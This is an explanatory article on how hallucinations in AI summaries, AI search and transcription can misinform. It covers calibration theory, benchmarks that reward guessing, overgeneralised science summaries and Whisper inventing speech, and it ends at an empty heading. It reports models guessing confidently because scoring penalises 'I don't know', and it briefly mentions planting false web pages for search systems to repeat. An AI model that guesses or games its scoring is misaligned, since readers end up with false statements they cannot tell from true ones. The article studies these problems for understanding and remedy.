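# How hallucinations in AI summaries and AI search can misinform

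## AI summaries and AI search, and why their errors may misinform

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes to stand in for something longer, such as an article, a message thread, a recorded meeting or a video. AI search applies the same technique to the web, so a person who types a query gets a written answer above the list of links or in place of it. Both came into everyday use in the few years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Both also produce some statements that are false or absent from their sources. Whether these errors misinform people is harder to determine than whether they exist, because the answer depends on what readers notice, what they come to believe and what they would have read instead.

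### What a language model does

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of Australia is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Canberra" and a lower one to "Sydney", which is wrong but often appears in similar sentences. To write an essay, the program picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

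The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of writing. After every batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. In a second stage, developers train the model on examples of helpful replies and on ratings of its own replies. This is why a modern chatbot answers a question instead of following it with another question.

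A language model summarises a document the same way it writes any other text. The software gives the model the document and the request ("summarise this in five sentences") as one long text, and the model writes the continuation. Including the document makes the model far more likely to write sentences that agree with it, but the model can still write sentences that don't. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or that the source does not support. A hallucinated sentence tends to read as smoothly as a correct one because the model produces both in the same way.

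### The products and their reach

The simplest product is a summary of something a person already has. Word processors and email programs have a button that condenses a document or a long exchange. Phones condense notifications into a line or two on the lock screen. Meeting software transcribes speech and has a model write minutes from the transcript, often with a list of who promised to do what. Google's Ask YouTube lets viewers ask questions about a particular video and get quick takeaways. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that more than 140 million people used it on YouTube's viewing page in June 2026. In May 2026, Pichai introduced Daily Brief, a morning digest of a person's inbox, calendar and tasks, in *I/O 2026* (2026). In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an average of 20% of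 respondents had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week.

On many queries, Google now shows an AI Overview, a short written answer with links, above every other result. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a custom version of Google's Gemini model works alongside the company's ranking system and writes from pages that the system has fetched, a method close to retrieval-augmented generation. Google offered the feature in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories a year later. By May 2026 it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Pichai, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, had more than 1 billion. By July Google had combined the two.

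Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google from one location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 13.7% of them produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. The overall rate may not hold for Google searches in general, because trending queries over-represent topics that are surging that day. The gap between questions and other queries is probably more informative, and suggests that inexperienced searchers, who may be more likely to type a full question, see more AI text than experienced ones.

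Google also limits AI Overviews on sensitive and fast-moving subjects. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, gives a British example: searches for the latest news on the Iran war produced no Overview, but searches for background on the war could.

AI assistants are chatbots that people choose to open and question. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, covered four of the best known: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. An assistant can answer from what its model learned in training, or search the web first and write from what it finds. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million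 a year before. ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion active users by November, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

The comparison in the headline *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* is loose. Southern (2026) notes that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data give a different result. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two search volumes.

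Company figures do not show whether anyone read the answers. Surveys give a better indication, though they depend on what people remember. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half of US adults used AI chatbots and roughly one in four used them daily. More people read search summaries. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% said they read them, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults now come across such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in an earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

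The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Across these nine countries, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026).

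News is a much smaller part of this. In its separate study of chatbots, the Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Of those who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% ask for the latest news and 34% ask for summaries of the news. In Canada and the United Kingdom, summarising is the most common use.

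### Summaries on request and summaries by default

People who open ChatGPT choose to consult an AI, but Google shows AI Overviews alongside the results to people who only chose to search. Xu and colleagues stress this difference and add that many people who see an Overview may not realise that a machine wrote it. The Reuters Institute similarly contrasts the deliberate use of chatbots for news with social media, where people often run into news while doing something else.

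Some AI summaries are only partly requested. One participant switches on the meeting summary, and everyone else receives the minutes. A phone's owner may have agreed to notification summaries months ago during set-up, and the phone has condensed messages since then without any further request. Someone may choose to read a news story without having asked for the bullet points above it.

Whether someone asked for a summary matters when judging the harm its errors could do. A person who requests one has chosen it over an alternative and can decide beforehand how much to rely on it. Someone shown a summary without asking hasn't made those choices, and may never have opened a chatbot. However, the original material is easy to reach in that case, since the links are just below an AI Overview and tapping a notification opens the full message.

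### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive. For example, a newspaper that misprints a medicine's dose has published misinformation, while a seller who invents a clinical trial to promote the medicine has produced disinformation.

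Errors in AI summaries are usually misinformation in this sense. No one at Google wants an AI Overview to give the wrong date for an election, and the definition applies without our having to settle whether a model can have intentions. The lack of intent doesn't change what readers end up believing, but it does affect the remedy, because the fault lies in how the product works rather than in someone's lying.

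People can still use these systems to deceive deliberately. Someone can plant a false story on a web page, hoping that a search system will fetch and repeat it. A campaigner can also share a screenshot of a summary they know is wrong, which turns an accidental error into disinformation.

The word "misleading" widens the definition to include summaries that can misinform even if every sentence in them is true. For example, a summary might report that a drug halved patients' symptoms but leave out that the trial had twelve patients.

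### The argument in five premises

The argument that these products misinform the public has five premises:

1. The systems regularly produce statements that are false or absent from their sources.
2. Readers seldom notice or check.
3. What they read changes what they believe, remember or do.
4. The errors reach many people, and people and other systems repeat them.
5. Those people would have been better informed without the AI answer.

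Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the modest conclusion that AI answers mislead some people. Suppose an AI summary of a council notice gives the wrong closing date for a public consultation, and a resident who reads only the summary puts that date in a calendar. The summary has misled that resident, regardless of how many others saw it or what the resident would have done without it.

The argument needs all three premises. Without an error, the resident has nothing false to believe. A resident who opens the notice loses only a minute to the error, and one who ignores the summary is unaffected. The premises must also be true of the same answers. Even if errors were common and checking were rare, few people would be misled if the errors were concentrated in answers that people do check, or in matters on which nobody forms a view.

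An invented example shows how the rates combine. Take a million answers, each with one reader. Let 5% of the answers contain a false statement, let readers miss it in 80% of those cases, and let a quarter of the readers who miss it come to believe it:

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 10,000 people with a new false belief.

Each rate applies only to the cases left over from the previous step, so a tool with a high error rate can mislead fewer people than one with a low error rate.

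Premise 4 adds scale. With a billion answers and the same rates, the number of misled readers rises to 10 million. Repetition can push it higher, because a reader may post the false statement, a website may copy it, and another AI system may later fetch that website as a source. The user figures for these products support only part of the premise, because they count everyone who sees an answer. Most of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews each month may never encounter a serious error.

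Even a very large number of misled people would not show that the products do harm on balance, because people can also end up with false beliefs when they read web pages, ask a friend, guess, or go without an answer. In the example of a million readers, a product that misleads 10,000 reduces the number misled by 5,000 if these alternatives would have misled 15,000, but increases it by 6,000 if they would have misled 4,000. A full comparison also has to include what people learn correctly, since someone who would have given up on a question may now get a true answer.

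Premise 5 makes this comparison, and it alone supports the strong conclusion that the products leave the public worse informed. To support that conclusion, "those people" has to mean everyone who sees the answers, including those who got a correct one. If it means only the people who saw an error, the premise is easy to accept but proves little. Similarly, passengers in train crashes would have been safer at home, but that does not show that train travel is dangerous.

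The two conclusions therefore need different evidence. Even a high error rate cannot establish the strong conclusion by itself. A finding that the average user learns more from AI answers does not refute the modest conclusion, because the resident who was given the wrong date still missed the consultation.

With most changes to these products, developers try to make premise 1 or premise 2 false. For premise 1, they improve the models and the selection of sources, or use abstention, where a system declines to answer or to show a summary when it is unsure. For premise 2, they add links, warnings and confidence labels to prompt readers to notice errors or to check. If either kind of change worked completely, the argument for the modest conclusion would fail. Partial success lowers one of the rates in the multiplication, and the number of misled readers falls in proportion. However, abstention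 has a drawback under premise 5, because a system that withholds its doubtful answers will also withhold some correct ones.

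## What counts as a hallucination and why models produce them

Premise 1 covers two different faults, because a statement can be false of the world or absent from its source. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Faithfulness is whether it agrees with the source that it summarises or cites, true or not. An invented museum notice shows how the two can come apart:

> The Harbour Museum opened in 1962. Admission costs £6 and is free on Sundays. The museum reopens on 1 May after repairs.

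Suppose that the museum really opened in 1926, and that whoever typed the notice swapped two digits. The rest of the notice is correct. An AI summary might contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the notice? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission is free on Sundays. | Yes | Yes |
| The museum opened in 1962. | Yes | No |
| The museum opened in 1926. | No | Yes |
| Admission costs £9. | No | No |

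Someone who has only the notice can catch the wrong price, but catching the wrong year requires outside evidence, such as a newspaper report of the opening. A summary can therefore pass every check against its source and still misinform.

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes an older distinction, which it credits to Maynez and colleagues (2020), between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. "Admission costs £9" is intrinsic, while "The museum owns forty model ships" would be extrinsic because the notice doesn't mention the collection. The extrinsic statement might well be true.

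Researchers don't use these words consistently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe extrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the training data or the outside world, which would exclude a true remark about the ships. The word "hallucination" is itself disputed. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. They also cite a philosophical objection that the word wrongly suggests misperception in a program that is indifferent to truth.

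### Hard cases

A hallucination can be either false or unsupported, so the 1962 date counts as one when a summary gives it as fact, even though the model copied the notice correctly. It doesn't count if the summary reads "according to its notice, the museum opened in 1962", because that sentence is true. Readers may come away with the wrong year either way, and a more faithful model wouldn't help them, because the error is in the notice.

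Outdated answers can also be hallucinations. If the museum raises its price to £8 in June, "admission costs £6" becomes false. A model that repeats the old price, whether from training or from an old page it fetched, is then hallucinating, even if the page fully supports the statement. Adding a date ("£6 in March") makes the statement true again.

If the model replaces 1962 with 1926 because of what it learned in training, the reader gets the right year, but the statement is still a hallucination because the notice doesn't support it. It also misinforms anyone who wants to know what the notice contains, such as an editor who has to approve it and now misses the typing error. A reader without outside knowledge can't tell that 1926 is correct.

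An omission alone is not a hallucination. The summary "The Harbour Museum is free on Sundays" contains nothing false or unsupported, but a family that relies on it in March will find the museum closed. An omission can produce a hallucination if it removes a condition. If the notice had offered free Sundays only to local residents, the same summary would have claimed more than the notice supports.

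An answer can also be true and well supported but about the wrong thing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They leave such cases out of their theory because nobody could find the error from the question and answer alone.

Müller and colleagues observe that all these categories describe how a text relates to a reference, not how it affects a reader. A hedged falsehood that the reader discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on. A count of hallucinations is therefore evidence only for premise 1, and under this definition it excludes misleading omissions.

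### Errors that come from learning to predict text

When researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different wrong answers, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai, who works at OpenAI, is the lead author of the 2025 paper on why models hallucinate. Models repeat falsehoods from their training data, but Kalai and colleagues prove that training on text would lead to errors even if every training document were correct.

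Their proof connects writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are correct texts from the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test as it stands, because it assigns a probability to every text. The researchers count a text as accepted if its probability is above a fixed threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors), and as rejected otherwise. They then show that a model which does badly on this test must also write errors:

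error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts, E is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Here, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the share of the training data those texts make up. Training tends to make this gap small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, which is what training rewards.

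A model can fail the test by accepting an erroneous text, which means it has given that text a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. It can also fail by rejecting correct texts. If the rejected correct texts make up 15% of the training data, a calibrated model also gives about 15% of its probability to the texts below the threshold. The correct texts among them are few compared with the possible errors, and each gets a tiny probability, so most of that 15% must go to errors.

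A question about someone's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones (V/E) is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the statements in a birthday test, it must give a wrong birthday at least 2 × 10% − 0.5% = 19.5% of the time.

No pattern links a name to a date, so a model can learn a birthday only if the date appears in its training data. Kalai and Vempala had shown in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibrated models must hallucinate on arbitrary facts like these, and the 2025 paper extends the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training.

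The facts that appear only once help estimate how much the training data missed. They are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once is more likely to meet a new one than a birdwatcher who has seen every species dozens of times. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, in which the share of observations that occur only once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. The full theorem subtracts corrections, but with a billion training examples and perfect calibration they lower the 20% by only about one percentage point.

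This also helps explain why models rarely get national capitals wrong. Capitals appear many times in training data, so almost none appear only once, and the theorem doesn't guarantee errors.

Other hallucinations have different causes. Academic references usually appear in several places, such as journals and authors' web pages, yet models have been prone to inventing them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models can also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. Models process the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

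### Errors that survive because tests reward guessing

The theorem applies to models that have not yet gone through the second stage of training, in which developers use example replies and ratings. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for these models. Developers can afterwards train a model to reply "I don't know", which makes it less calibrated in the sense above but lets it avoid errors. According to the paper, finished chatbots still guess because the usual tests reward guessing.

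Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Even with a 1% chance, it scores higher on average by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. With t = 0.75, the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) The model with a 60% chance of being right now expects

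0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. A model with exactly a 75% chance would break even, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to costs of 1 and 9 points.

Of the ten influential tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, could give an admission of ignorance 3 or 4 out of 10, against 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations in it. The effect on rankings can be large, as results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show:

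| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong more than three times as often. If each error lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −56.2.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, and with a stated penalty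 of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence of how much guessing they cause in finished products. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so developers evidently consider more than accuracy scores. Training experiments test the effect of incentives more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

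People's preferences may add to the problem. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred confident falsehoods, or falsehoods without any warning, to an admission of ignorance. If the people who rate replies during training share that preference, training on those ratings will teach models to guess.

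### Whether any model could be free of hallucination

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make the stronger claim that a model will hallucinate on some inputs however well developers train and grade it. They treat a model as a computer program that turns each input into an output, and a hallucination as any output that differs from the correct one.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) gives a short version of the proof. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one can in principle list all possible models, and likewise all possible inputs. The proof defines the correct answers so that the answer to input 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to input 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the construction returns to each model infinitely many times, every model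 is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The "correct answers" in this proof are artificial, defined so that each model fails, but some natural questions have the same effect. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues point out that people ask chatbots whether a loop in their code will end. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the impossibility results that step-by-step reasoning and other internal methods cannot fully remove hallucination, and that models will need outside help such as retrieval and human checking.

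A model could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer some questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it uses only a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of limited use, and Imamura examines how much a system that is never wrong can answer. In standard theories of arithmetic, no program that always gives a response can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on everything else. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. This limit doesn't apply to every subject, since a program can correctly answer every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

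In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility theorem but argue that it has little practical importance. Errors on infinitely many inputs can still be extremely rare if those inputs seldom come up. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that developers can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like, given enough good data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

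"Enough" may be a very large amount, because a model has to learn each arbitrary fact separately. The proof also assumes that correct answers stay the same over time, so it doesn't cover outdated ones. But for AI summaries and search, Suzuki and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. Any computer can store the year a museum opened. *Hallucination is Inevitable* acknowledges that its proof does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and a wrong year or price is such an error. The theorem therefore gives almost no support to premise 1, which depends on how often the systems make errors in ordinary use.

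### When the model has the source in front of it

Much of this theory concerns answers from memory. A model that summarises the museum notice has the price in its input, so it hardly matters how often that price appeared in its training data. The result about facts that appear once in training data is therefore much less relevant here.

Kalai and colleagues extend their inequality to models that respond to a prompt, which can include a document. If we count a summary as valid when the document supports it, the inequality ties the model's error rate to how often it would misjudge whether a summary agrees with the document. Judging this should be much easier than judging whether a stranger's birthday is correct, but it can still be difficult if the document is long, if an important condition appears several pages after the claim it limits, or if the summary requires a calculation.

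The letter-counting failure shows that a model can err even when the input contains the information it needs, since the question itself included the word "DEEPSEEK". Long inputs add another difficulty. Mohsin and colleagues argue that models can effectively use much less text than their stated limits allow, partly because training gives them too little practice with information far into a long input.

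Retrieving documents helps when the model's training data lacked a fact. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, propose retrieval as one of two "escape routes" from the impossibility results. But a search engine combined with a language model is still a computer program, so the same proof applies unless the documents supply answers that no program could compute. Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that, under ordinary grading, a system still scores best by guessing when its search finds nothing conclusive.

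The evidence about grading is thinner for summaries, because the ten tests consist largely of exam questions, mathematics and programming. One of them, IFEval, includes summary tasks, such as summarising a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without commas. But it grades whether the reply follows the instructions, so a summary could contain invented facts and still pass.

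## How summaries misstate text, speech, images and video

Shortening a text creates its own opportunities for error, as these invented minutes of a council meeting illustrate:

> The council voted by 6 to 5 to close Mill Lane Library on Saturdays from June. Councillor Reid proposed the change. Councillor Okafor said it might save £9,000 a year. Saturday loans have doubled since 2023. The council will review the decision in September.

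A summary half as long might read: "The council voted to close Mill Lane Library, which will save £9,000 a year. Councillor Okafor proposed the change." Almost every word comes from the minutes, but a resident would think the library is closing for good and the saving is certain, and would blame the wrong councillor.

These errors come from ordinary summarising, which requires dropping words. The easiest words to drop are those that limit a statement, such as "on Saturdays", or express doubt, because the sentence reads just as smoothly without them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models tend to sound decisive rather than express uncertainty, and so seldom use words like "possibly".

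The mistake about Okafor comes from merging neighbouring sentences in the minutes that name two councillors, which can lead a model to attribute one councillor's action to the other. This kind of error is more likely when a summary combines unrelated items, as Apple's notification summaries did when they condensed several news alerts into a single line.

Some systems handle a long source by having a model summarise each part and then summarise the summaries. If the first round drops a detail, later rounds cannot restore it. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test that uses long recordings from wearable cameras, reports that layered summaries sometimes blur or omit isolated details. A model can also rely too heavily on the earlier part of a text. The study of product reviews described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* measured this bias, among others.

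### Omission, overgeneralisation and changed framing

Every summary leaves things out. A missing detail is an omission if the reader needs it, which depends on what they want to do. Suppose a summary of council minutes says, "The council voted to close Mill Lane Library on Saturdays from June," but leaves out the minutes' mention of a review in September. Someone planning a visit doesn't need to know about the review, but a resident who wants to get the decision reversed does.

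A summary overgeneralises when it applies a claim to more people, places, times or circumstances than the source does. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of ways to detect hallucinations, gives an example from finance. The source says that use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025. The summary says that "digital advisory adoption rose 12%", as if this were true of all clients everywhere. A reader who checks only the number will miss the error, because the number matches the source.

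Changed framing is a shift in emphasis or tone that leads readers to judge the same facts differently. The council minutes mention both a possible saving and the growth in Saturday loans, so they support two different summaries. "Councillors closed the library on Saturdays even though Saturday loans have doubled" makes the vote look careless, while "Councillors trimmed the library's hours, which might save £9,000 a year" makes it look prudent.

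An overgeneralisation counts as a hallucination because the source doesn't support the wider claim. But a tally of hallucinations misses omissions, and it can also miss changes of framing, which often don't count as hallucinations.

### Overgeneralised science

Scientific papers are a useful test of overgeneralisation because their conclusions usually come with explicit limits. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. The ten models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The researchers tested the newest ones in March 2025.

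They called a conclusion "generalised" if it did any of the following:

- made a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", rather than about a specific or counted group;
- reported a result in the present tense rather than the past;
- recommended an action rather than describing a finding.

The researchers counted a summary as overgeneralised if it had a conclusion of this kind and the original had none. They didn't judge whether the wider claims were true.

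One of the originals concluded that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two doses and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a safety claim that the original conclusion didn't make.

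Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries, out of 100, had one. For the right-hand column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
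| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the summaries of abstracts it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop thinking of one, but they haven't tested that explanation. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

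Some of the paper's most striking figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. It describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 abstracts and 89 of the 100 summaries, about four and a half times as many. The odds rose much more steeply, from 20 against 80 to 89 against 11.

The same caution applies to the comparison with human writers. For the 100 full articles, the researchers collected summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for other experts. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press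 offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might do worse than *Journal Watch*.

Coverage of the study has itself overgeneralized the findings. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, none written by Llama. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that chatbots produced inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt, and it counts conclusions that were broader than the original, which need not be inaccurate.

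The counts also include changes that would mislead hardly anyone. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The study counts this change of tense as an overgeneralisation, just like the sweeping claim about dulaglutide, so its percentages do not measure how often summaries are seriously misleading. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but recommends treating its conclusions with caution, first because of how it defines overgeneralisation.

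Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but the pattern is uneven. With the plain request, GPT-3.5 Turbo added 14 generalised conclusions to the 20 in the medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo added 30, ChatGPT-4o added 45 and ChatGPT-4.5 only 21. The number added by Meta's models rose from 31 to 69. The researchers recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but the support for that advice is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude they tested. It added 20 generalised conclusions, almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, but its increase fell just short of statistical significance while ChatGPT-4.5's just reached it.

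All ten models are now old, and later evidence is less direct. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, interpret claims about whole categories. The models rated these claims as more credible than people did. This may help explain why models write them so readily, but the study doesn't measure how often newer models overgeneralise in summaries.

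*SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" held steady. The drop would be consistent with researchers having models polish their abstracts and losing some of the caution in the process, but other changes in the field could have had the same effect. If AI editing is the cause, some qualifications are missing from the abstract before anyone asks for a summary.

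### Words that nobody spoke

Meeting summaries, and many video summaries, start from a transcript. A modern transcription program works much like a language model, except that it predicts each token from the sound as well as the preceding words. Errors are less likely when speech is clear. During a pause or a burst of noise, the sound provides almost no information about what to write, but the program may keep writing anyway. It is then most likely to produce text that accompanied similar sounds in its training data. OpenAI trained its transcription program Whisper on recordings and transcripts from the internet, which helps explain why Whisper sometimes transcribes silence as "Thanks for watching".

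In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) reported testing Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text program, in 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Explicitly harmful content, such as violence or a false claim about a person, appeared in 38% of these inventions. In one case, Whisper turned a remark about a boy and an umbrella into a statement that he had killed a number of people. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

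A 1% rate of invented text per short recording can add up over a meeting. If a transcript had 200 segments, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance may be lower in real meetings, since most speakers pause less than people with aphasia.

Later measurements focus on audio that contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that Whisper repeatedly produced certain phrases, so software can find and delete them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) tested one version of Whisper on a collection of city noises and traced more than 75% of its hallucinations to three of the 20 attention heads in the part that writes the text. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier information affects the next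 token. Retraining those three heads cut the hallucinations by more than 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the problem in Whisper, but little evidence of how often today's meeting software invents words, because companies use different programs and often filter out silence first.

A transcription error is especially hard to catch once a model has summarised the transcript. If the transcription program invents "we'll announce it on Friday" during a pause, the minutes may list a Friday announcement. A participant who checks the minutes against the transcript will find that they agree. Only the recording or someone's memory of the meeting could reveal the error.

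### Charts and photographs

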